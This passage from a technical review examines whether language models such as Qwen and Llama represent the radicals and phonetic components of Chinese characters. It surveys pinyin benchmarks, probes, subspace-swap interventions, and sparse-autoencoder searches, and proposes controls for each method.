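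These experiments show that a network can learn the patterns of phonetic components from a few thousand characters if it receives the components as input. They don't test whether a network extracts the components from ordinary text, and they can't be repeated unchanged on Qwen, which doesn't receive the components.

### Rare characters and the sounds that models retrieve

Rare characters that occur in a model's training text offer a partial substitute. In *Phun-Bench*, Yue, Shen and Lu (2026) asked models for the pinyin of 5,345 characters with a single pronunciation, grouped by the three levels of China's official character list. Three Chinese students did the same for a sample of 100 characters from each level.

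| Correct pinyin | Frequent characters | Less frequent characters | Characters for names and technical terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 84.0% | 27.9% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 99.8% | 92.4% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 99.3% | 91.2% | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 99.8% | 82.2% |
| People | 98% | 72% | 46% |

The Chinese-trained models got more of the rare pronunciations right than the students did. Copying the phonetic component gives the right sound at most about half the time, so DeepSeek-V3 must have learned many of these pronunciations individually.

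Yue and colleagues then tested whether models can use information about pronunciation. They rewrote four-character idioms with other characters that sound the same, for example turning 人杰地灵 (a remarkable place produces outstanding people) into the meaningless 仁截帝聆, and asked for the original. People were right almost every time. Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters was right 35% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 66%, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, reached 98%.

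The weaker models contained most of the necessary knowledge. When Yue and colleagues split the task in two, the same Qwen model correctly converted 95.5% of the altered idioms to pinyin and recovered 95.4% of the originals from pinyin. If the two steps are independent, doing both should succeed about 91% of the time, far above the 35% the model achieved directly. Yue and colleagues suggest that models connect characters that sound alike through an explicit pronunciation, or "sound layer". Models such as DeepSeek-R1 often convert the characters to pinyin first in their written reasoning, which fits this hypothesis. But the hypothesis is based on outputs, and the study didn't examine hidden states to see whether such a layer exists.

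Another of their tasks helps to interpret the weak results for tone. Models had to choose which of four words sounds most like a given word. When the best answer differed only in tone, as with 纪要 (jìyào, minutes of a meeting) and 机要 (jīyào, confidential), models that reason before answering were no longer generally worse than people. Ignoring tone is harmless in that task because the answer that differs only in tone is correct, whereas in PinyinBench such an answer is wrong. Both results would follow if models gave tone little weight when comparing sounds.

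In a footnote, Yue and colleagues dismiss the possibility that components give away the answers, because models often fail to decompose characters correctly. That doesn't rule this out, since models recognise components better than they list them and might represent parts that they can't name. The paper's own example replaces 人 (rén, person) with 仁 (rén, benevolence), whose phonetic component is 人. Still, the models' low scores without reasoning suggest that such clues didn't help much.

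Wrong answers on the rare characters could provide a more direct test. People who don't know a character usually give the sound of its phonetic component. If Qwen3 misread the rare character 煔 as zhan, that would suggest it had information about the phonetic component, 占. A single error could be a coincidence, so researchers would need to compare how often wrong answers match the phonetic component with how often they match components assigned at random. *Phun-Bench* reports only how many answers were right, but its characters and code are public, so this analysis would not require a new benchmark.

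## Testing whether a model uses the two parts separately

A probe can find information in a hidden state that the rest of the model never uses. Later layers multiply the hidden state by their weights, so if those weights all give zero along some direction, changing the state in that direction does not affect the output, however well a probe can decode it. Tone in Qwen2.5-7B may be partly like this, since it is easy to decode from the embedding but hard to steer. Similarly, Ji and colleagues found that initials and finals were easier to decode in the audio-trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B than in the text-only model, but harder to steer.

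No published study appears to have changed both the radical and the phonetic component of a character such as 铜 (copper) inside a model to test whether the model uses them separately, but the methods for this are well developed.

### Adding, erasing and swapping

The invented hidden states from the four-character example can illustrate all three methods. They were (3, 4, 1) for 铜, (3, 0, 1) for 铂 (platinum), (1, 4, 1) for 桐 (paulownia) and (1, 0, 1) for 柏 (cypress). The first number depends on the radical and the second on the phonetic component.

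The simplest method adds a direction v, multiplied by a chosen strength c:

h′ = h + c·v

The direction from metal to wood, (−2, 0, 0), turns the state of 铜 into that of 桐. But adding it to the state of 柏, which already has the wood radical, gives (−1, 0, 1), which matches none of the four characters. So the result depends on choosing a suitable strength and starting point.

Erasing removes the information in a subspace. Let R be a matrix whose rows are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace. Then Rh gives the state's coordinates in the subspace, and multiplying by Rᵀ (R with its rows and columns exchanged) turns them back into a full-length vector. Subtracting that vector erases the subspace by projection:

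h′ = h − RᵀRh

With R = (1, 0, 0), the state of 铜 becomes (0, 4, 1). This hasn't made the radical neutral, because in this model any first number below 2 means wood. A safer version moves the state to the average m within the subspace:

h′ = h − RᵀR(h − m)

The average state is (2, 2, 1), so 铜 becomes (2, 4, 1), halfway between metal and wood. If the model relies on this subspace, it should now fail at questions about the radical but still answer questions about 同. If it still answers both, it may be using a second copy of the radical information stored elsewhere.

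Swapping developed from activation patching, in which a researcher copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The researcher stores the state of one part of the model during that run, then runs "The Colosseum is in" with the stored state in place of the normal one. If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", that part matters for recalling the location.

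Patching a whole state transfers everything in it. A subspace swap transfers only the coordinates in R and keeps the rest:

h′ = h(铜) + RᵀR(h(柏) − h(铜))

For the radical, R = (1, 0, 0) gives (1, 4, 1), the state of 桐. For the phonetic component, R = (0, 1, 0) gives (3, 0, 1), the state of 铂. Unlike adding, swapping doesn't require choosing a strength, because the new values come from a real character.

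This formula assumes that the two parts occupy perpendicular subspaces. If they don't, the swap also transfers some of the other part. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general version that transforms the state with any invertible matrix, swaps some of the resulting numbers, and transforms the state back. This can separate two parts even if their directions are only 45 degrees apart.

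### The double dissociation

If a model uses the two parts separately, the two swaps should have opposite effects.

| State at 铜 | Answer about the radical | Answer about the phonetic component | Matching character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 钅 metal | 同 | 铜 |
| Radical subspace from 柏 | 木 wood | 同 | 桐 |
| Phonetic subspace from 柏 | 钅 metal | 白 | 铂 |
| Whole state from 柏 | 木 wood | 白 | 柏 |

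Psychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. They use it to argue that two abilities are separate when one brain injury impairs only the first and another impairs only the second. Both swaps are necessary because, if the radical swap changed only the answer about the radical, the model's answers about phonetic components might just be hard to change. The second swap shows that they can change while the answer about the radical stays the same.

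The test should measure at least four outputs: the radical, the phonetic component, the meaning and the pronunciation. For the radical, a researcher could prompt the model with 铜字的部首是 ("the radical of the character 铜 is") and measure the log odds of 木 against 钅 (log P(木) − log P(钅)). Log odds are better than counting changed answers, because the probability of 同, the phonetic component, could fall from 99% to 60% without changing the model's answer. The character should come before the question, so that the model's internal state at 铜 is the same whichever question follows.

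*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built on the same idea, using facts about cities, verbs and other things. Its Cause score is the share of swaps that change the intended property to the new value, and its Iso score is the share that leave another property unchanged. In Llama2-7B, replacing the whole state averaged only 40.5% across the two scores on new items, while the best learned subspaces averaged 60.1%. A swap that did nothing would average about 50%, with an Iso score near 100% and a Cause score near zero, so a study of Chinese should report the two scores separately. *MIB* (2025) similarly found that replacing the whole state in Google's Gemma-2 2B failed to isolate a city's country, while a learned subspace did so with high accuracy in the middle layers.

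### Controls for the swap

The usual control is a random subspace of equal size. It is easy to beat because a random subspace with 32 of the 3,584 dimensions in Qwen2.5-7B contains on average only 0.9% of the squared difference between two characters. A harder control is a subspace trained in the same way on shuffled component labels.

Opaque characters, whose radicals don't match their meanings, can show whether the radical subspace represents the written radical or the character's meaning. Suppose a researcher replaces the radical subspace of 柏 (cypress) with that of 错 (wrong), an opaque character with the metal radical. The model should now answer "metal" if the subspace represents the written radical, but not if it represents meaning, because 错 has no metallic meaning. 汞 (mercury) has the water radical but names a metal, so using it as the source should produce "water" if the subspace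 represents the written radical and "metal" if it represents meaning.

The characters 清 (qīng, clear), 轻 (qīng, light) and 猜 (cāi, to guess) allow the same test for the phonetic component. 清 and 轻 share only their sound, so a swap between them that transferred only pronunciation would change nothing. 清 and 猜 share only the component 青, so a swap that transferred only the component would change nothing, while one that transferred pronunciation would turn qīng into cāi.

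### Phoneme directions in Llama 3.2

The closest worked precedent is a study by McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025), *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, of how Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, produces rhymes in English. They first trained a linear probe to tell from a word's embedding which of 44 English phonemes, or speech sounds, it contains. The probe predicted the right phonemes for about 96% of words, compared with 42% when they trained it on random embeddings. The paper doesn't say whether the probe had been trained on those same words, so the 96% may partly reflect memorisation.

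The probe has one list of weights for each phoneme, and they used these lists as directions. They gave the model a prompt asking for words that rhyme with "leet" and changed the word's embedding E:

E′ = E + c(μ − ξ)

Here ξ is the direction for the vowel in "leet" and μ the direction for the vowel in "let". Raising c shifted the model's predictions from words with the first vowel to words with the second. This is better evidence than the probe score, but the paper gives only examples and no overall success rate.

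Next, they used activation patching to find the parts of the model that use this information. They ran the rhyming prompt with pairs of words such as "clean" and "track", which led to the answers "keen" and "back". They then patched each attention head, a part of a layer that copies information between positions in the text. Head 13 in layer 12 had the largest effect, 0.48 on a scale where 1 is the full difference between the two answers. The next largest was 0.19.

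At the end of the prompt, this head attends to the word that needs a rhyme. When McLaughlin and colleagues translated its output into vocabulary items, they found tokens that sound similar to that word, some in other scripts. For "plush", one was an Arabic token for "sh". This suggests that the head's output carries information about sound and not just English spelling. In a manual check of 100 words, the model's top ten predictions included a correct rhyme only when the head's output contained similar sounds. For a quarter of the words, the output contained similar sounds but the top ten still had no correct rhyme, so the head isn't the whole mechanism.

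McLaughlin and colleagues also compared the arrangement of the vowel directions with the standard vowel chart, which places vowels by tongue position. When they reduced the directions to two dimensions, vowels made at the front of the mouth were separated from those made at the back, and the order within each group mostly followed how open the mouth is. A few vowels, such as /a/ and /ɪ/, were out of place. They drew a new chart to fit these results, so its match with the model isn't independent evidence.

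Most of the procedure would work for Chinese. A researcher could turn a probe's weights for 钅 and 木 into directions, add their difference to the embedding of 铜, and use patching to find the heads that carry information about components to the answer. The task would have to change, though, because rhyming depends on sound, and a Chinese rhyming task would test finals rather than phonetic components. A component test needs a task about written form, such as choosing which of two characters shares a part with 铜.

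The comparison with a chart has no obvious equivalent for components either. Vowels vary continuously with tongue position, so some should be closer together than others, but no standard chart shows how far 同 should be from 白. Components also provide far fewer examples than vowels, which each occur in a great many words. Ma and Gao's set of compounds has only about seven characters per phonetic component, so a direction for 同 would be based on very little data.

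### Swaps that work for the wrong reason

An intervention can put a model into a state that no ordinary text produces. In a geometric example from Grant and colleagues, the natural states fill a circle, and combining the horizontal position of one state with the vertical position of another can give a point outside it. They also found that three common methods, including subspace swaps, produced states that differed measurably from natural ones. Such a difference is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but it can activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

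Makelov and colleagues describe a case in which a swap itself produces the effect it appears to reveal. Suppose the two relevant numbers in each state are (1, 0) for 铜 and (−1, 0) for 柏. The first number differs between the characters, but later layers use only the second, which is the same for both. Swapping along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 changes the state of 铜 to (0, −1). Because the second number has changed, the model's answer may change too, even though the two characters don't differ in any way that the model uses.

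Patching the whole state exposes this error, because it changes only the first number and the answer stays the same. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) recommend comparing the effect of every learned subspace with that of a whole-state patch. They studied distributed alignment search, a popular method that trains a subspace so that swapping it produces the desired answer. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, one direction learned this way moved the model's judgment of a film review three times as far as swapping the whole final state did. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained the direction to match the effect of the whole swap instead of rewarding larger effects.

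They also prove that if the changes are small, the effects of swapping perpendicular parts of a state approximately add up to the effect of swapping all of it. This provides a check for 铜 and 柏. When the question is about the radical, swapping the radical subspace should have nearly the same effect as swapping the whole state, and swapping either the phonetic subspace or the remainder should have almost no effect. If swapping the radical subspace has a larger effect than swapping the whole state, something in the remainder must be counteracting its effect.

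Another check, measuring how far the changed state is from natural ones, can be misleading. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested it by adding hidden pathways to four language models, including Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways did nothing on ordinary test prompts, so Liu and Chen could tell exactly which successful interventions depended on them. On a task about gendered pronouns, those interventions tended to leave the state closer to its natural neighbours than the genuine successes did, so a distance check would have favoured the wrong interventions.

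Liu and Chen instead limit the activity of later layers to its normal range and check whether the effect survives. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, almost no successful interventions failed this check. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successful interventions on a grammar task failed it when the search for a subspace excluded the one that normally carries the information. Liu and Chen made this setting difficult on purpose, but the result is relevant here because Qwen is the obvious model for a study of Chinese characters. The check can still miss unnatural combinations of activations that are each within their normal range.

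### Directions that carry more than one property

A swap can also fail because the subspace contains more than the intended property. In McLaughlin and colleagues' experiment, a small shift from the vowel in "store" towards the vowel in "let" sometimes produced words with the vowel in "leet". This happened with several starting words, so it probably reflects how the vowel directions are related. Changing the metal radical to the wood radical could similarly introduce the bamboo or grass radical, and a researcher who compared only metal and wood would miss it.

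The verb results in *RAVEL* are the nearest English parallel to separating meaning from sound. With familiar verbs in new prompts, intervening on the best method's subspace for pronunciation changed the pronunciation in 44% of cases and left other properties unchanged in 84%. Intervening on its subspace for definitions changed the definition in only 21.5% of cases. On new verbs, these rates of successful change fell to 25% for pronunciation and 6.5% for definitions. Because the method was trained explicitly to leave other properties unchanged, its limited success suggests that meaning and sound are only partly separable in Llama2-7B, at least at the layer and position Huang and colleagues tested.

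How much an overlap between two directions matters depends on how often the properties they represent occur together. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) measures this by multiplying the overlap by the average product of the directions' strengths. By this measure, an overlap between the directions for the metal and wood radicals would matter little, because few characters have both. The same overlap between the directions for the metal radical and metallic meaning would matter much more, because those two often occur together.

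Changing one part could also alter how the model uses the other. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that changing one site at a time generally can't detect this, so researchers need to make both changes together. For Chinese, a researcher would measure the effect of the phonetic swap on 铜 with and without the radical swap. If the model uses the two parts independently, the effects should be about equal. Kadu and colleagues used this kind of test on two connected attention heads in GPT-2 and found that changing the first altered the effect of changing the second by only 2.6% of that effect's typical size.

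### Recalling a memorised decomposition

A model that represents only meaning and pronunciation could still produce a clean double dissociation on 铜 and 柏. The radical swap might change "metal" to "tree" while keeping the sound tóng, and that meaning and sound together are enough to identify 桐. The model could then recall the parts of 桐 and give exactly the answers in the table.

Using combinations that rarely or never occur as characters reduces this risk. For example, replacing the radical subspace of 错 (wrong) with that of 柏 combines 木 (wood) with 昔. That combination is at best a very rare character, so the model is unlikely to have memorised its parts. If the model then gives the radical as "wood" and the phonetic as 昔, but still gives the meaning as "wrong", recall is a poor explanation. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the swap may have put the model into a state it has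 never been in.

A model can answer questions about components through this kind of recall, so a better test would use tasks where components help but aren't mentioned, such as guessing the pronunciation or meaning of an unfamiliar character. If a model misreads the rare character 煔 as zhan, the sound of its phonetic component 占, swapping the phonetic subspace should change the pronunciation to match the new component. Swapping the radical subspace should change the model's guess about the meaning but leave the pronunciation as zhan.

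## Searching for component features with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns, without labels, a large dictionary of directions from a model's hidden states. The researcher then searches the dictionary for directions that match radicals or phonetic components, whereas probes and interventions require choosing a property, such as the metal radical, in advance. Sparse autoencoders already exist for several Qwen models, but no published work appears to report a direction for a radical, a phonetic component or a pinyin sound in any of them.

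### Superposition

A language model probably represents far more features than there are numbers in its hidden state. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks represent the extra features as overlapping directions. Each number then contributes to many features, so examining the numbers one by one reveals little.

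For example, a model could fit three radicals into two dimensions by spacing their directions 120 degrees apart, with metal at (1, 0), wood at (−0.5, 0.87) and water at (−0.5, −0.87). A metal character has the state (1, 0). Multiplying the state's numbers by the matching numbers in each direction and adding the results gives a score of 1 for metal and −0.5 for each of the others, so ignoring negative scores leaves only metal. If all three features were active at once, they would cancel out. Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at a time, which suits radicals because a compound normally has only one.

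### How a sparse autoencoder works

For a hidden state h, the autoencoder computes a long list of activations f and then a reconstruction ĥ:

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. Each row of the matrix W_enc produces one activation, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The second line is the decoder, which multiplies each dictionary direction (a column of W_dec) by its activation and adds them all to a constant vector, b_dec. Training adjusts the matrices and constants to reduce a loss with two terms:

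loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ f_i

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty whose strength λ the researcher chooses. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could use thousands of directions for every state, and none of them would need to correspond to anything recognisable.

Some designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for seven Qwen models in *Qwen-Scope*. A hidden state in one of these models, Qwen3-8B, has 4,096 numbers. Each dictionary for that model has about 65,000 directions, of which at most 50 or 100 are active for any token. Researchers often call the directions "features", although a learned direction may not match any property that the model uses.

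### Labelling the directions

The directions in a new dictionary are unlabeled. To label one, researchers run the model on a large amount of text, collect the passages where the direction is most active and look for what they have in common, usually with the help of another language model. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic method, in which this second model compares passages with high and low activations and proposes a concept. Researchers then check whether the concept predicts the activations on other passages.

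This method could easily mislabel a component. If a direction is active on 河 (river), 湖 (lake) and 洗 (to wash), the labels "water" and "characters with 氵" fit equally well. A direction for 同 would be active on 铜 (copper), 洞 (cave) and 筒 (tube), whose meanings have little in common. A labelling model that is poor at breaking characters into parts might not notice that they share 同.

Researchers can also interpret a direction from the autoencoder's weights. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) multiplies a direction's encoder weights by the embedding of every token to find which tokens should activate it. In Llama-3.1-8B, this revealed coherent groups of tokens for many directions in the early layers, but for almost none after the first third of the model. For Chinese, a researcher could rank all characters this way and see whether those with 氵 come first. But the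 paper's automatic filter would miss a direction for 氵, because it requires the top tokens to have similar spellings, and characters such as 河 and 洗 have nothing in common as strings of text.

### A search for the water radical

A more direct search starts from a list of characters. The researcher places each character in several neutral sentences, runs the model and the encoder, and records which directions have an activation above zero. Precision and recall then measure how well activation on each direction distinguishes characters with 氵 from the others.

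The table gives invented results for four directions and 1,000 characters, 100 of which contain 氵. The last direction responds to E6 B4, the first two bytes of some characters with 氵. It is relevant only if the tokeniser splits those characters into bytes.

| Characters | Total | Radical direction | Watery-meaning direction | Direction for 没 | Direction for E6 B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watery meaning, with 氵 (湖 lake) | 80 | 74 | 76 | 0 | 5 |
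| Other meaning, with 氵 (法 law) | 20 | 18 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Watery meaning, without 氵 (川 river) | 30 | 1 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Other meaning, without 氵 (书 book) | 870 | 7 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Precision | | 92% | 71% | 100% | 100% |
| Recall | | 92% | 78% | 1% | 6% |

The first direction passes both checks because it fires on most characters like 法 and almost none like 川. The second fails both, but its precision would be 91% without the 30 characters like 川, so a careless researcher could still label it "water radical".

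F1 makes the mistake easier to see. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat both a concept and a direction as sets of examples and use F1 to score how well they match. They stress that the direction that best matches a concept may itself be better described by another concept. The second direction has an F1 of 0.74 for the radical but 0.91 for watery meaning, so "water" is the better label. A fixed threshold would miss this. *Tree SAE*, which tests autoencoders on the first letters of English words, counts a direction as representing a letter if its F1 exceeds 0.4, and by that rule the second direction would count as representing the radical.

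The third direction fires only on 没 (méi, not), a very common character that contains 氵. Its precision is perfect, and counting occurrences in ordinary text instead of distinct characters would also inflate its recall, since 没 might account for a large share of the water characters there. The fourth direction is harder to detect because it fires on an opaque character and ignores all characters like 川. Unicode lists all 64 characters that begin with E6 B4 under the water radical, so the direction's precision would stay perfect however many characters the researcher tested. The two warning signs are its low recall and the fact that every character it fires on begins with the same token.

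High precision can also arise by chance in such a large dictionary. If 65,536 directions each fired on three of the 1,000 characters at random, about 64 would fire only on water characters. The researcher should choose a direction using half the characters and report its scores on the other half. Repeating the search for random sets of 100 characters, matched to the water characters in frequency, would show how high the best F1 can get when there is no real feature to find.

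### The same search for 青

A search for the phonetic component 青 (qīng) again needs characters like 猜 (cāi, to guess), which has the component but not the sound, and 轻 (qīng, light), which has the sound but not the component. Suppose a direction fires on 7 of 8 characters that contain 青 and are pronounced qing or jing, none of 3 that contain 青 but sound different, and 10 of 12 that are pronounced qing or jing but lack 青. Its precision for 青 is 7 out of 17, or 41%, and its recall is 7 out of 11, or 64%. The direction tracks sound, but if the researcher had left out characters like 轻, its precision for 青 would have appeared to be 100%.

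A direction for sound is plausible, since Ji and colleagues could read and partly change initials and finals in Qwen2.5. They did not use an autoencoder to look for one.

Phonetic families are so small that a single missed character can change recall by nearly ten percentage points, so a convincing result would need to show the same pattern in many families. Rare components are also harder for an autoencoder to learn, because they contribute little to the training loss.

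### Why a dictionary may favour whole characters

The sparsity penalty can make a dictionary less likely to learn component directions even when a model's states contain them. In the invented four-character example, the state of 铜 (copper) was (3, 4, 1) and the average state was (2, 2, 1). With the average as b_dec, a dictionary could rebuild 铜 from a metal direction (1, 0, 0) with activation 1 and a 同 direction (0, 1, 0) with activation 2. The activations sum to 3, so the sparsity penalty is 3λ.

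Alternatively, the dictionary could have one direction for the whole character 铜. That direction, scaled to length 1, needs an activation of only √5, or about 2.24. Both dictionaries rebuild the state perfectly, but the whole-character dictionary has the lower penalty. It also uses one active direction instead of two, which helps in designs that allow only k active directions. With four characters, both dictionaries need four directions. For Ma and Gao's 4,341 compounds, a whole-character dictionary would need 4,341 directions and a component dictionary at most 781. A dictionary of 65,000 directions has room for either, although it must also cover everything else in the text.

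A sparse autoencoder is more likely to find a mixture of component features and whole-character features than only one kind. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues show that an autoencoder can merge two features when one always accompanies the other. They call this feature absorption and first demonstrated it with the first letters of English words. In Google's Gemma-2-2B, one direction fired on most words beginning with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but a separate direction fired on "short" instead.

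The direction for "short" pointed only slightly along the "starts with S" direction that a probe had found, with a similarity of 0.12, but it was about five times as active on "short" as the main direction was on other words. Switching off the "short" direction strongly affected the model's ability to name the first letter, but this effect disappeared when Chanin and colleagues first removed the part that pointed along the probe's direction. The information about S was therefore still in the model's state, but the dictionary represented it as part of the direction for "short".

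Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including some they trained on Qwen2 0.5B. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. They also prove, for a simplified case, that absorption lowers the loss.

Chinese characters fit this pattern, since every 法 contains 氵 just as every "short" begins with S. A direction that really represents 氵 might therefore fire on many less common water characters but not on 法, 没 or 海 (hǎi, sea), which are common enough to have their own directions.

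Absorption also complicates the opaque-character test. If a direction fires on 湖 but not on 法, it may represent watery meaning, or it may represent the radical but fail to fire on 法 because 法 has its own direction. Less common opaque characters, such as 沮 (jǔ, dejected), are a better test because they are less likely to have their own directions. The researcher can also find the direction that fires on 法 and check whether it partly aligns with a radical probe. This alignment is evidence about written form only if the probe has already passed the tests for meaning.

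### Split, insensitive and unstable directions

A feature can also split into several directions. In one sparse autoencoder trained on Gemma, Chanin and colleagues found separate directions for words beginning with lowercase and uppercase L. To detect splits, they add directions to a small classifier one at a time and count a split when an added direction raises F1 by more than 0.03.

The water radical might similarly split into directions for rivers, liquids and washing. Together they could cover most characters with 氵, and each would raise the classifier's F1. But combining three directions for meaning doesn't make them represent written form, so the combined set would have to pass the same tests with 法 and 川 as a single direction.

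Other directions sometimes fail to fire on text that fits their labels. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), Tian, Tian and Hu asked a language model to write new passages similar to those that activate a direction, then measured how often the direction fired on them. Of 1,347 directions with clear interpretations in a Gemma dictionary, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages and 23 on at most a fifth. On average, directions in larger dictionaries fired on a smaller share of the new passages. A water direction might therefore fire on 湖 in a travel guide but not in a news report, so the search needs several sentences per character. Tian and colleagues' method would need adapting for components, because a model asked for similar passages would probably copy their meaning rather than their characters' components.

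The results also depend on the dictionary's settings. Chanin and colleagues found that first-letter directions tended to have high precision and low recall in dictionaries with few active directions per token, and low precision and high recall in dictionaries with many. Training also starts from random weights, so a second run on the same data can produce a different dictionary. A direction that appears in only one dictionary is weaker evidence than one that reappears under other settings and starting weights.

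An untrained network is another useful control. Its embeddings are random, but each token has its own, so an autoencoder could learn directions for individual characters that look interpretable even though the network has learned nothing. For characters split into bytes, it might also learn a direction for the bytes E6 B4 that a researcher could mistake for a feature for the water radical.

### When a probe works better

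Simple probes often detect a known property better than sparse autoencoders do. Peng and colleagues describe an evaluation by Kantamneni and colleagues on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on an autoencoder's activations did no better than classifiers trained directly on Gemma's hidden states. Peng and colleagues suggest that this is because the autoencoder reconstructs the hidden state imperfectly and so loses some of its information. No autoencoder matched the linear probe in the first-letter experiments either.

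A carefully controlled probe is the better way to test whether a model represents radicals, because radicals are a known property and already have labels. Peng and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are more useful for discovering concepts that no one has specified in advance. For Chinese, they might reveal groupings that standard labels miss. For example, a feature that fired on 章 (chapter) and on other characters containing 早 would suggest that the model had learned the popular description of 章 as 立 above 早 rather than the traditional analysis.

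### Dictionaries for Chinese-trained models

The Qwen-Scope suite is the best available starting point. It covers every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, with dictionaries of about 32,000 to 128,000 directions. Deng and colleagues trained the dictionaries on text from Qwen's pretraining data. For most of the models, a researcher could compare two dictionaries of the same size, one allowing 50 active directions and the other 100.

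Deng and colleagues report one direction for Chinese and another for classical Chinese. Suppressing the first stopped a model from mixing Chinese into an English answer, and strengthening the second made a model continue a modern story in a classical style. They also found directions for toxic text and repetition. They report none for radicals, phonetic components or pinyin, but they don't describe searching for them, so this is weak evidence that none exist.

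The characters being tested should not come first in the test sentences, because the dictionary may be unreliable there. Deng and colleagues excluded unusually large hidden states from training, and in two of the models these occurred most often at the first token of a text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also excluded large states when testing six of the dictionaries for Qwen3-8B, and reports that the suite's exact cutoff is unspecified.

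Other dictionaries are less suitable. He and colleagues trained theirs on three Qwen3 chat models using FineWeb-Edu, which consists of English educational web pages, so the training data probably contained few examples of most Chinese characters. In June 2026 they promised to release the weights in the following months. *Strengthening Target-Language Features* (2026) uses an existing dictionary of 131,072 directions for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a close relative of a model that Ji and colleagues probed. However, the paper selects only directions for whole languages.

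In *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), Wang, Yang and colleagues trained several kinds of autoencoder on Qwen3.5-9B. Some processed one token at a time, and others averaged the hidden states over passages of 32 to 512 tokens. In a random sample of directions, 17.2% of those from a standard token-level autoencoder passed a test for stable meaning, compared with 34.8% from one trained on averages. Averaging may help find topics, but it would blur the differences between individual characters, so a search for components needs a token-level autoencoder.

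Directions for Chinese also exist in models trained mainly on other languages. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* lists the tokens that such directions promote in Llama 3.2 1B. One direction promotes tokens including 锦, 到, 则, 干, 场 and 苏. 到 (dào, to arrive) and 则 (zé, a rule) both contain 刂, "knife", but the other four don't, so the overlap is probably a coincidence. The traditional analysis also treats 刂 as the sound part in 到 but as a meaning part in 则.

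### What a result would show

If a direction fired on characters containing 氵 regardless of their meaning and first token, and reappeared in other autoencoders, it would be good evidence that the model represents the written radical. It would be more persuasive than a probe in one respect, because the autoencoder learned the direction without component labels. But the researcher would still have used labels to choose it from tens of thousands of directions, and only an intervention could show that the model uses it.

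At least two such directions would be needed to show that the model represents the two parts of a character separately. For 铜 (copper), both would have to be active: one for the radical, which also fires on 错 (wrong) but not on 洞 (cave), and one for the phonetic component, which also fires on 洞 but not on 错. If the dictionary instead had one direction for 铜 as a whole, the model could still represent both parts, because absorption can hide them.

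Finding no component directions would therefore be weak evidence that the model lacks them. Running the same search on the simplified version of CNM-BERT, which adds an average of component vectors to its input, could show whether the search can find them. The negative result would be much more convincing if an autoencoder recovered components from that model but not from Qwen, and a well-controlled probe also found nothing in Qwen.
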